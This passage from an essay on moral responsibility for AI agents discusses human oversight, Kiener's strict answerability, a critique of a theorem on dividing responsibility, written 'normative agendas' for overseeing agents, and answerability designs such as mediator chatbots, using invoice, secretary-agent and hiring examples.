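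One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, participants could always select the action that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash and felt they knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

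The one-action group also chose faster and more accurately in the first nine videos, while the other three groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. But the gain in accuracy was built into the experiment. An earlier report on the same participants, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), explains that the one action was always correct, so participants in that group could go wrong only by not selecting it. If a real system removed the right action by mistake, the overseer could do nothing about it. The report also found that people with one action felt less autonomous and saw the work as less meaningful, and that these differences grew over the ten videos, which could matter in a job that lasts for years.

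These results concern felt responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility. Nobody in the four groups could have prevented the tenth crash, but those with six actions to choose from, all of them pseudo-options for that crash, felt more responsible.

Participants with a choice had something to answer for, because they had picked one action over others. They also explained each decision in writing. One wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path." Such an answer can be good even if the drone crashes, so participants could be answerable for their choice without being to blame for the crash.

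Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can safely remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they warn that designers may be tempted to leave people with pseudo-options. Pseudo-options might still make people feel responsible, because people in their study felt about as responsible with two actions as with six. If the invoice company gave its clerk a choice between "Pay now" and "Pay in an hour", the clerk might well feel responsible for paying the fraudster. Conversely, a clerk with full records and a working stop button might feel like a spectator and still be answerable for ignoring an obvious warning.

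The statement that participants rated, "I was responsible for the crash", is also ambiguous. It could mean that they caused the crash or that they deserved blame for it. Participants rated the AI system as responsible too, and Faas and colleagues take this to suggest that participants treated it as a moral agent. But people might call a faulty brake responsible for a car crash without thinking that the brake did anything morally wrong.

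### Tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" because they had long worried that a human could be involved in an attack without really controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of this control and proposes two necessary conditions for it. The account builds on Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsible people act from a process that responds to reasons.

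The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The invoice company has good reason to pay only accounts that belong to its suppliers. If the agent would submit an invoice whatever the account number, it doesn't track that reason. A clerk who reliably stopped payments to any other account could make up for this, since the agent and the clerk together would then track the reason.

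A system can track "proximal" reasons, which concern the action at hand, but miss "distal" ones, such as plans, values and commitments. For example, Baum and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that brakes and merges whenever it should but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one human involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to be morally responsible for it. This person need not be the one watching. A manager who decides to use the agent despite knowing that it doesn't check account numbers could meet the condition without seeing the screen. A clerk who can stop the agent but doesn't know what it checks would not meet the condition.

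Tracing is closely related to answerability and accountability, because it requires someone who can properly be responsible. Tracking is closer to attributability. If an agent responds to a person's values, we may learn something about that person from its conduct. But Baum and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that some moral reasons apply to everyone. Everyone has reason not to pay fraudsters, for example, so an agent that refuses to pay them isn't tracking any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A finance director, unlike a passer-by, has a special duty to protect the company's money. This helps to identify whose reasons the agent should track, but someone in that role must still understand the agent well enough to answer for using it.

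### Reviewing single actions or totals

An overseer who understands the agent and has a working stop button still has to decide what to look at. Baum and colleagues argue that people who review every action an agent takes lose the benefit of delegating, while those who review only the overall pattern may find a harm only after it has happened.

Checking all 600 invoices at four minutes each would take 40 hours a day, the full working day of five clerks. The company could instead review the totals at the end of each month. It might then notice a large payment to a new account, but by then the 48,000 euros would be gone.

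Even if the company could review every action, it would sometimes miss the problem. In Baum and colleagues' example, the secretary agent has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the research group is committed to supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Similarly, the agent might have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, yet end up sending confidential work to half a dozen people.

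Overseers can answer for different things depending on the kind of review they do. Someone who approves each refusal can give reasons for each one, but may never have judged the overall pattern. Someone who sees only the weekly totals, like the clinic's doctors once they check only a sample, can defend the process but not a particular refusal.

Gaube and colleagues treat reviewing results over days or weeks as a separate layer of oversight, meant to prevent future harm. Such a review can protect students who ask next week, but not those the agent has already turned away. The delay matters less when people can reverse the agent's actions. For example, the head of the group can offer a student another meeting, but can't recall a manuscript that others have read.

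Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. The head of the research group could still answer for the rules written in advance, even when nobody reviewed a particular refusal.

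## Whether someone must answer for harm that no one could foresee

Rules written in advance can cover only the harms somebody thought of. Suppose the head of a research group writes careful rules, tests the secretary agent and reads its logs every week, and the agent still harms someone in a way nobody could have predicted. Blaming anyone would be unfair, but the person harmed may still want an explanation, and it isn't obvious whether anyone owes them one.

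### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams called what the driver feels "agent-regret", which combines deep sorrow with the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to the death. A passer-by may also be very sad, but does not have this wish.

Kiener uses the case to ask about responsibility. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents the "Lorry Driver Paradox", a set of three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. In the terms of Kiener's disagreement with Shoemaker, the conflict is between these claims:

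- The driver has to answer to the child's family for the death.
- People have to answer only for what reflects their own judgment.
- The death does not reflect the driver's judgment.

Shoemaker concludes that the driver does not have to answer for the death. Kiener thinks the driver does, and therefore denies that people answer only for what reflects their judgment. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has to guard against hitting people. This is strict moral answerability, the obligation to answer for a harm even when one was not at fault.

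The driver can answer briefly by telling the parents that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

The word "strict" comes from law, where a defendant can be strictly liable however careful they were. Under strict answerability, the driver has to respond when the family asks, but he can still escape blame by showing that he took care. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, compares this with criminal-law rules that reverse the burden of proof.

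Giving an excuse is one way of answering for harm, an idea Kiener credits to Duff. This is a reply to some critics who think strict answerability is a contradiction in terms, presumably because morality excuses people who did nothing wrong. In *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal*, Duff (2009) discusses a person who damages someone's property in an accident they could not reasonably have expected. That person has an excuse and should face neither moral blame nor a conviction, but they could still owe the owner an account of what happened.

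### The argument for answering without fault

Kiener's argument builds on the work of the legal philosopher John Gardner. It has five steps:

1. If people don't do what they have reason to do, the reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing.
2. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, and his precautions failed to achieve their aim.
3. So he now has reason to do the next best thing.
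4. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect the family and hurt them further.
5. Answering to the family is a central part of avoiding that disrespect, so it is part of the next best thing.

Gardner's example for the first step is a parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach but doesn't manage it. Even if the parent had a good excuse for staying at home, they should take the children the next day or, if that is impossible, make it up to them or at least apologise.

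The second step is harder to accept, because Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to conform to, and the driver did everything his obligation required. Kiener replies that the driver failed in another sense, because his precautions were meant to prevent a collision and one happened anyway. It might be simpler to start from the reason behind the obligation. The driver had a reason not to hit the child, and he hit the child, so he failed to conform to a reason in Gardner's sense, even though nobody can criticise him for it.

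The last two steps depend on how bad it would be for the driver to shrug and walk away. Most people would find that callous. But a witness who refused to tell the parents what happened would also be callous, and the witness isn't answerable for the death. So callousness alone doesn't show that the driver is responsible.

Kiener argues that the driver owes the family an answer because only he can explain the precautions he took and assure the parents that he did not treat their child's life lightly. Giving the parents a right to demand this also recognises that the accident has harmed them far more than the driver. Kiener offers the argument as the best explanation of what people owe each other after such an accident, not as a proof.

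### Shoemaker's objection about opportunity

As Kiener describes Shoemaker's view, a harm reflects someone's judgment if they still endorse their reason for causing it, or if it makes sense for them to look back at their decision and change how they decide in future. The driver never had a reason to hit a child, and he has nothing to change because he already drove carefully.

Another version of the objection concerns opportunity. People who answer for their conduct explain how they responded to the reasons for and against it. The driver could respond to the reasons against speeding or driving with worn brakes, and he did. But he had no opportunity to respond to the fact that a child was about to run into the road, because he couldn't have known it.

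Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, base strict answerability on a "prior opportunity for precaution". The lorry driver had this opportunity before the accident, when he could check the brakes and choose a safe speed. He knew that lorries can kill people, so he had a chance to respond to the most important reason against careless driving.

This reply works less well when no precaution would have helped. Suppose the brakes were perfect and the lorry was moving slowly, but the child jumped out from behind a parked van a metre ahead. Only leaving the lorry at home would have saved the child. The driver had an opportunity to be careful, but being careful would not have prevented this death. Kiener accepts this consequence and holds that people can be answerable for a harm even when guarding against it was not guaranteed to prevent it.

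But then the driver seems to be defending his precautions and his decision to drive, both of which reflect his judgment. Shoemaker could agree that people can ask the driver about those. But Shoemaker's view doesn't explain why the child's parents can insist on an answer from this driver in particular. Hundreds of other drivers may have taken the same precautions that day, and the parents have no claim on them. The parents have standing to demand an answer from this driver because he killed their child, even if his answer is about brakes and speed.

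The same reasoning applies to David, the care home manager whose lifting robot injured Tom. On Shoemaker's view too, others can ask David why he thought the robots were safe enough. Strict answerability adds that Tom is entitled to the answer because he was the one injured.

### Accidents of a familiar kind

Kiener's condition concerns kinds of harm, so it is easier to meet than it first appears. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Amazon's engineers may not have foreseen that particular suggestion, but people who build a voice assistant clearly have to guard against it giving children dangerous advice, and this was advice of that kind.

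Some harms may be of a kind that no one had a duty to guard against. Suppose the invoice agent sends all its payments at exactly three o'clock, and the burst of traffic triggers an unknown fault in equipment at a nearby hospital. The company contributed to the harm. But Kiener describes the general obligation as guarding against the risks normally associated with an activity, and hospital breakdowns are not normally associated with paying invoices.

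Strict answerability therefore covers unpredictable accidents of a predictable kind more easily than entirely new kinds of harm. Kiener's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so someone at the company may still have to answer to the hospital, even though the condition doesn't show that anyone should. A lot also depends on how broadly people describe the harm. "Disrupting other people's computers" sounds like something that a company running an agent should guard against, while "breaking hospital equipment by paying invoices" does not.

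### From a gap to an abundance

If answerability does not require fault, many people may have to answer for a single accident. Kiener imagines Carol, who designs software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns the car. The software makes the car speed up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had to guard against crashes, so both are answerable for it.

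In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up and crash. If they hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done the same. For Kiener, only Dan is answerable for the crash, because the backup system played no part in it. The grades in *AUDITA* would instead halve Dan's score because there was a backup.

With a real car, many people are in Carol's position, since engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and executives may all contribute to a crash. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has to guard against its usual risks, and concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people where Matthias saw a responsibility gap.

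The assumption that everyone has this obligation seems too broad. Suppose a programmer wrote a free tool for sorting dates, and a car company used it without telling anyone. It seems odd to say that the programmer owes a crash victim an explanation. If answerability depended on having a real opportunity to take precautions against crashes, people like this programmer would be excluded, but many others would still be answerable.

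Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because nobody has the means to hold hundreds of people answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Picking out a few seems less unjust when they are only questioned than when they are penalized, because questioning Carol first doesn't excuse Dan. People can also reduce the problem by volunteering to answer. Baum and colleagues think the problem is manageable for their oversight scheme.

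A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that there are plenty of people to question but nobody to blame. Kiener responds that there is a gap only if responsibility is needed as well as missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call this a gap. If people already have to explain what they did, reassure the victims and show that they took care, Kiener doubts that we also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault.

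This is persuasive for the lorry driver, but less so for the avoidable accidents that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, where no single person had everything needed to prevent the harm. Each person may have a good answer, and the victim may still reasonably think that something went wrong which nobody has put right. The remedy is probably a better division of duties, since blaming people who each have a good excuse would not help the victim.

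### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Kiener. Their "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem" states that when humans and AI agents influence each other and the agents are autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility can cover every outcome.

In their model, each participant i receives a share of responsibility, ρᵢ, for each type of outcome. Participants can be humans or AI agents. An acceptable division has to satisfy four axioms:

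| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Anyone with a share must have made a causal difference to the outcome | If ρᵢ > 0, then i's causal effect > 0 |
| Foreseeability Bound | Nobody's share may exceed the probability they could give the outcome when they acted | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one participant has a share above some minimum, τ | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some i |
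| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 | Σρᵢ = 1 |

"Attributability" here means causal contribution and has nothing to do with character or values.

The theorem applies only if a feedback loop includes at least one human and one AI agent. If the invoice agent submits a payment and the clerk's decision doesn't affect what the agent does next, there is no loop. If the agent sees a rejection and rewords its next request, the clerk and the agent form a loop.

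The conflict arises when the agents' autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/|C_min|, where |C_min| is the number of participants in the smallest such loop. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 for each agent. One is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is the fraction of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs don't reveal. They then take the lowest product among the agents in these loops, which they write as Λ̂.

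The proof considers an outcome that only the participants in the smallest loop can affect, so nobody else can have a share of the responsibility for it under Attributability. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each participant can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ̂, because each would have to predict agents whose reasoning they cannot see. The Foreseeability Bound limits each share to that probability, so the shares total at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ̂). If Λ̂ is above the threshold, the total is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness. The proof doesn't use Non-Vacuity.

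One of their invented examples is a trading firm whose smallest loop has three participants. When the agents' autonomy is 0.7, each participant can have a share of at most 0.3. The shares then add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In a hospital example, a physician works in a loop with a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender. The lower of the two models' autonomy scores is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67, so there is no conflict under the theorem.

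### Whether more oversight could help

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that no added transparency, explanation or auditing can remove the conflict if the agent's level of autonomy stays fixed. They accept that a tool which helps people understand an agent's beliefs could remove the conflict, but they count this as reducing the agent's autonomy. The same is presumably true of an approval step that stops the agent from doing things its supervisor would reject.

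So the claim rules out less than it seems to. An oversight board that only decides who is responsible after a loss can't make the loss more foreseeable, but a screen that shows the clerk how the agent reached its recommendation might, and most people would call that screen a form of oversight.

Using foresight as a limit on responsibility has a deeper problem. Suppose a careful lorry driver has a one in ten million chance of killing someone on a given trip. If the driver does kill someone, the Foreseeability Bound caps the driver's share of responsibility at one ten-millionth. Nobody else could foresee the death much better, so the shares add up to far less than 1, and Completeness fails even without an AI agent or feedback loop. The bound would also give a drunk driver at most a small share of responsibility for a fatal crash, because even drunk drivers usually don't kill anyone.

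The proof also doesn't justify its step from unpredictable agents to unforeseeable outcomes. If the trading agents' interactions produce a small loss on nine days out of ten, traders can predict a 90% chance of a loss tomorrow, however little they understand the agents. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the final limit of 1 − Λ̂ does not. The arithmetic after this omission is correct, but the threshold is not a reliable test of whether people can be responsible for what a system does. Tibebu and Shemtaga's tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups don't address this problem, because they check only that the model behaves as its formulas predict.

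### Whether the shares must add up to one

Under completeness, responsibility is a fixed quantity, so a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejects this, writing that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, each assassin is fully responsible for the death, even though the other is too.

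Kiener agrees, and extends the point to cases in which both bullets were needed to kill the victim. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argued that people are responsible only for the proportion of an outcome they cause. Kiener replies that causing part of an outcome differs from partly causing it. If two thieves each take 24,000 euros from a company, each causes part of the loss, whereas each assassin partly causes the death rather than causing half of it.

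How much each person contributed is also hard to say because, as Bernstein points out, it depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy, an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributed more than one whose bullet was not enough on its own. If it means making a difference, the second assassin contributed more, because the victim would have lived if that assassin had not fired.

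Tibebu and Shemtaga give three reasons for Completeness, but none of them requires a fixed total:

- Roman law held that every actionable harm has someone to sue. That requires at least one defendant, not shares that add up to 1.
- They cite Bovens for the view that unassigned responsibility leaves a void in governance. But his definition of accountability asks whether a forum can question and judge an actor, which doesn't depend on the actor's share.
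- A legal test for causation asks whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both assassins can pass this test in full.

They also cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. This seems to count against their argument, because if two defendants are each fully liable, their shares add up to 2, although the victim can't collect the money twice.

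Tibebu and Shemtaga consider whether some responsibility could stay unassigned. If the shares only have to add up to at least γ, the threshold rises to 1 − γ/|C_min|, which is about 0.83 for a loop of three and a γ of 0.5. But this still assumes that the total is meaningful, and someone who agrees with Zimmerman has no reason to require any particular total. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest that assigning responsibility to groups, without requiring individual shares to add up, might avoid the conflict.

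Because a fixed total of responsibility is shared among the people in a loop, adding people to the smallest loop raises the threshold. If no smaller loop remained, a company could avoid the theorem's conflict by adding seven people to a loop of three, even if none of them understood the agents any better. In practice, that would probably make it harder to find anyone who could explain a loss.

### Blame, compensation and answers

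Without Completeness, a smaller conflict remains. If nobody can foresee an outcome with a probability of at least τ, nobody can have a share of at least τ, and Non-Vacuity fails. This is close to Matthias's argument that people can't be responsible for what they could not predict. That argument is most plausible for blame, although the case of the drunk driver shows that blame can't be proportional to the probability of harm. If everyone at the trading firm took reasonable care and nobody could have expected that kind of loss, there may be nobody to blame.

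Compensation is different because the amount of money is fixed. If investors lose a million euros, the amounts that the firm, its insurers and the investors bear must add up to a million. Completeness therefore makes sense for compensation, but the Foreseeability Bound does not, because a court or a contract can make the firm pay for a loss it could not have predicted.

Two people at the firm can each owe the investors a full answer. Kiener's view is the most convincing here, at least for losses of a familiar kind and for people who had a real chance to take precautions. A trader who did everything right may have very little to explain, while the executive who decided to let the agents trade without limits may have a great deal, even if nobody could have predicted the particular loss.

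## Designs that would enable overseers to answer

The executive at the trading firm may owe the investors an explanation but be unable to give one, because nobody recorded why the firm let its agents trade without limits. An organisation can prepare for such questions by having someone write down in advance how an agent should act and why, so that this person can later answer for the policy. An overseer can also answer for a single decision if the system presents reasons that the overseer can weigh. These measures help the people harmed only if the organisation also requires somebody to reply to them.

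### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written reasons a "normative agenda", and they call writing, inspecting and revising one "anticipatory oversight". Their example of a secretary agent shows why the head of the research group has to write these reasons down. A human secretary would gradually learn how much the head cares about students, and the head could check by asking whether the secretary understood why this mattered. An AI agent hasn't learned the job this way, and a conversation may not reliably change what it does next week.

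The approach builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of an automated process into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Because monitoring every step would defeat the purpose of delegating, overseers must do more of the work beforehand, by planning and teaching, or afterwards, by learning from the results. They still intervene while the agent is working, but the agenda determines when the agent must hand them a case.

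An agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with illustrative entries for the secretary agent and the invoice agent.

| Content | Secretary agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first if they conflict | Keep up with messages, but put students ahead of the press | Pay on time, but pay late rather than pay the wrong account |
| Limits on what the agent may do | It may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished manuscripts | It may pay known accounts but may not change a supplier's details |
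| Considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students often ask at short notice and depend on the head's advice | A late payment can hurt a small supplier |
| Triggers for handing a case to a person | The agent is about to turn down the same student twice | The invoice gives an account that the company has never paid |

Some of this already comes with the head's roles, such as the duty to supervise students and the university's rules on confidentiality. The head mainly has to decide what should happen when roles conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

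Nobody could foresee every such conflict, so Baum and colleagues ask only for the reasons the head can state now. The head can test a draft on simulated messages, put the agent to work, and then read the record and revise the agenda. Reading the record may reveal a commitment the head had never put into words, for example if the head finds a week of refusals to students unacceptable. It may also reveal cases the agenda left open, and it gives students a chance to object.

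Reasons written in advance are more credible than reasons given afterwards, which people may have made up to fit what happened. If the head wrote in March that students come first, nobody can suspect the head of inventing this commitment in June to placate an angry student, though the student can still doubt whether the head ever acted on it.

### Three requirements for the system

Baum and colleagues set three requirements for any system that is supposed to put an agenda into practice.

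*Articulability* means that the head can express the agenda as reasons, including reasons that can outweigh or cancel each other. Suppose the head lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists. This permission should lapse if the journalist is an old collaborator, and no list of exceptions would cover every such case. A system that accepts only a closed list of rules therefore fails the requirement, even if it always acts correctly. A system that reduces the reasons to a numerical target also fails.

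*Inspectability* means that people can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, both one at a time and in aggregate. The record also has to be short enough to read, so a million justifications would not meet this requirement even if every one were correct.

*Modifiability* means that when the head revises a consideration, the agent's behaviour changes reliably and soon. A system is not modifiable if each revision requires a full round of training, or if the head's next inspection covers work the agent did before the change took effect.

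An agenda does not constrain an agent unless something enforces it. Developers can enforce it by training the model to respond to it, building checks into the agent, or restricting the agent from outside, for example by cutting off its access to certain files. Baum and colleagues describe one design in which a "moral module" determines which kinds of action are permissible, another module selects the most effective of these, and a guard blocks everything else.

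They also argue that the three requirements together lead to strict moral answerability. Articulability fits answerability because the head must be able to give reasons. Inspectability fits the idea that the head owes these reasons to particular people, such as the students. The link between modifiability and strictness seems weaker. Strict answerability depends on an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which being able to revise the agenda is supposed to provide. But someone who thinks nobody has to answer for faultless accidents could still want agendas that are easy to change. Modifiability is good engineering on either view, so it gives little independent support to strict answerability.

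### Who answers for which failure

When the secretary agent harms someone, Baum and colleagues determine who has to explain what by asking whether the agenda covered what the head's role required, and whether the head inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks demanded. They don't ask whether the head foresaw or controlled the particular message, because the head gave up that kind of control by delegating.

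| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the agenda or the inspection, but harm happened anyway | A confidential draft leaks in a way that no earlier record suggested | The head, without blame |
| Specification failure: the agenda was incomplete or unsuitable | The head never mentioned students | The head, who may be to blame |
| Inspection failure: nobody properly compared the record with the agenda | A month of refusals to students goes unnoticed | The head, who may be to blame, or the provider if the record was unreadable |
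| Translation failure: the system didn't put the agenda into a form the agent could use | "Students come first" becomes a search for the word "student" | The provider |
| Compliance failure: the agent didn't follow the agenda | The agent sends out a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |

Sometimes the head and the provider both have to answer. If the manuscript goes out because the ban failed, the provider has to explain the failure, and the head has to explain why relying on the ban seemed safe.

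These failures may be hard to tell apart. Suppose the head wrote "protect confidential work", and the agent sent a draft to a co-author's student. The provider can say the instruction was vague, and the head can say the agent ignored it. Coeckelbergh points out that the parties to an accident may have an interest in misrepresenting what they contributed. Records of how the agent handled similar cases in simulation would help, because they would show what the head had reason to expect and would have been made before anyone had a motive to shift the blame.

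### Reasons an overseer can weigh

With an agenda, the head can answer for a pattern of refusals. An overseer who approves single decisions also needs reasons specific to each case. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a computer system to help choose candidates for a management job. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because it is biased against Black women. Herbert follows the recommendation, and he has good reason to rely on the system because a trustworthy body has accredited it. He knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he can't answer for the discrimination, much as Anscombe's man at the pump can't answer for poisoning the household.

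In another version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no reason. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive. He can't tell whether he or the system is mistaken, so either keeping or dropping her would be arbitrary.

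Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations adds nothing to Herbert's decision when it agrees with him. When it disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive, he loses the knowledge he needs to be responsible for what he decides. They accept that Herbert could go by track record where either he or the system has clearly done better in the past, but point out that it is hard to establish who would have been the best person for a job.

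Herbert needs the reasons behind the recommendation in a form he can compare with his own. Such an explanation lists the most important facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, how much weight it had, and whether any cancelled another. Herbert can then tell whether any disagreement with the system is about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about what they show.

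Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and as a sign that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A simpler explanation might state only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. That wouldn't show him which role the bribe played, so he would have trouble seeing where he and the system disagreed. With the fuller explanation, he can accept one of the system's reasons, reject the other and defend his choice with reasons of his own, even if they are bad ones.

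Baum, Mantel and colleagues are mainly interested in accountability. They think that April deserves an explanation but should also be able to resent and blame somebody for discriminating against her. They add in a note that the system's reasons would also enable Herbert to be answerable, because he could cite the considerations he thought justified his decision.

A complex AI system may not have reasons to give. It may have no process that resembles reasoning, or one that people can't access or follow. Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that model. They point out that people also simplify when they explain their own actions. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, go further and argue that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own practical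 reasons.

An approximate explanation may be good enough for some purposes. If Herbert learns that April has less experience than the other candidates, he can check this and adopt it as his own reason, which will support his decision whether or not it produced the ranking. But if April's postcode lowered her ranking and the explanation omits it, Herbert may approve a discriminatory decision and sincerely defend it with innocent reasons. The company would therefore need to test these explanations in the same way as the invoice agent's written reasoning.

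### Someone who has to reply

People who have suffered harm often want more than reasons. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe someone who borrows a friend's car and parks it safely before a passing driver scrapes it. The borrower isn't at fault, but still owes the friend an account of what happened and perhaps help with the police report. Following Duff, they count apologies, remedies and reforms as answers too. They think demanding answers is justified largely because it makes people more responsible in future.

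Vallor and Vierkant think AI systems often create a "vulnerability gap", in which the people behind a system don't have to face those it harms. Suppose a clinician misses a disease and the patient is left permanently disabled. The clinician may be no better at explaining the error than an automated system that made the same mistake, but has to face the patient, with a reputation and perhaps a job at stake. If the automated system made the mistake, and the only medical professional involved checked a sample of its diagnoses and never met a patient, the organisation would shield the people behind the system.

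This seems right, but the person who faces those affected should be able to act on their complaints. If a hospital sends a receptionist to face the patient, it has only created another moral crumple zone.

In a real case, a member of staff told Kathryn, a hospital patient with endometriosis, that she would receive no more opioids, but didn't explain why. She later discovered that an automated system had given her a high risk score for addiction because it had counted opioids prescribed for her pets as her own. The hospital had bought the system from another company, which used data from pharmacies, the state and other healthcare providers, so it wasn't clear who should answer her questions.

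Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, use her case to illustrate a prototype chatbot, which they call a "mediator agent". The dialogue has three stages:

- **Explanation.** Kathryn asks why the hospital stopped her treatment, and can correct any information that is wrong.
- **Action update.** She asks the hospital to change the decision. Its staff check the prescriptions and restart her treatment.
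- **Remedy.** She asks the hospital to make up for the harm, for example with money or a promise to change the system, and can accept or reject its offer.

The chatbot passes her to a human representative if she asks for one or if it can't answer. To do this, it needs a list from the hospital showing who holds each role. The list may be the most useful part of the design, because to write it the hospital has to decide who must answer for the risk score.

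Research from the same University of Edinburgh project gives some idea of which answers people want. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews and focus groups in health, finance and government. It tentatively found that people want to know how a system works, why it reached a decision and who else relies on it, and that they accept answers from the system itself when little is at stake. *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (Hatherall and Sethi, 2025) adds that people often need answers about what a system will do in future and how it reflects the organisation's values.

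Better answers may not make people trust an organisation more. *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations and remedies from mediator agents made no difference to trust. But Kathryn is entitled to know why her treatment stopped, whether or not the answer makes her trust the hospital more.

The person who answers for an agent needs authority, time and the power to refuse. Baum and colleagues insist that organisations treat the time needed for inspection as a fixed requirement, because a person without support will fail even if the software is good. The power to refuse matters because a manager without it can report the company's decision but can hardly defend it as a personal judgment. This power must cover the use of the agent as well as single decisions. For example, a manager who thinks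 nine minutes is too short for 60 invoices must be able to stop using the agent until the clerk has longer.

Besides recognised standing, the people affected need the resources to use it, as Baum and colleagues point out. For a supplier, this might mean a named person to write to, a deadline for the reply and access to the part of the record about its invoice.

### The invoice case, redesigned

Suppose the company makes one payments manager the agent's principal, and the manager writes an agenda like the one in the table. About 12 of the 600 invoices each day list a bank account that the company has never paid. The agent holds these and passes them to the clerk, with the main reasons for and against paying. For the 48,000-euro invoice, the screen shows that the supplier and the amount match earlier invoices, that the account number is new, and that the supplier's request to change it came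 by email.

The clerk has ten minutes for each of the 12 invoices, or two hours a day, and can refuse any of them without asking permission. The agent pays the other 588 without human approval. Every Friday the manager spends two hours reading the totals and a sample of payments, and revises the agenda if necessary. Every supplier has the manager's name and a promise of a reply within five working days.

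This would probably have stopped the original fraud, because the clerk would have rung the supplier about the new account. But if the fraudster had also broken into the company's records and replaced the supplier's phone number, the clerk would ring the fraudster, who would confirm the change, and the company would pay the fraudster. When the real supplier asked what happened, the clerk, the manager and the provider could explain much more than they could before.

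| Who answers | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | "The system recommended it, and I had nine seconds." | "I saw that the account was new, so I rang the number in our records. The person who answered confirmed the change." |
| Manager | "Our clerk approved the payment." | "I decided that a call to the number in our records was enough. I didn't consider that someone could tamper with it. We now check changes to phone numbers as well, and we will pay you on Friday." |
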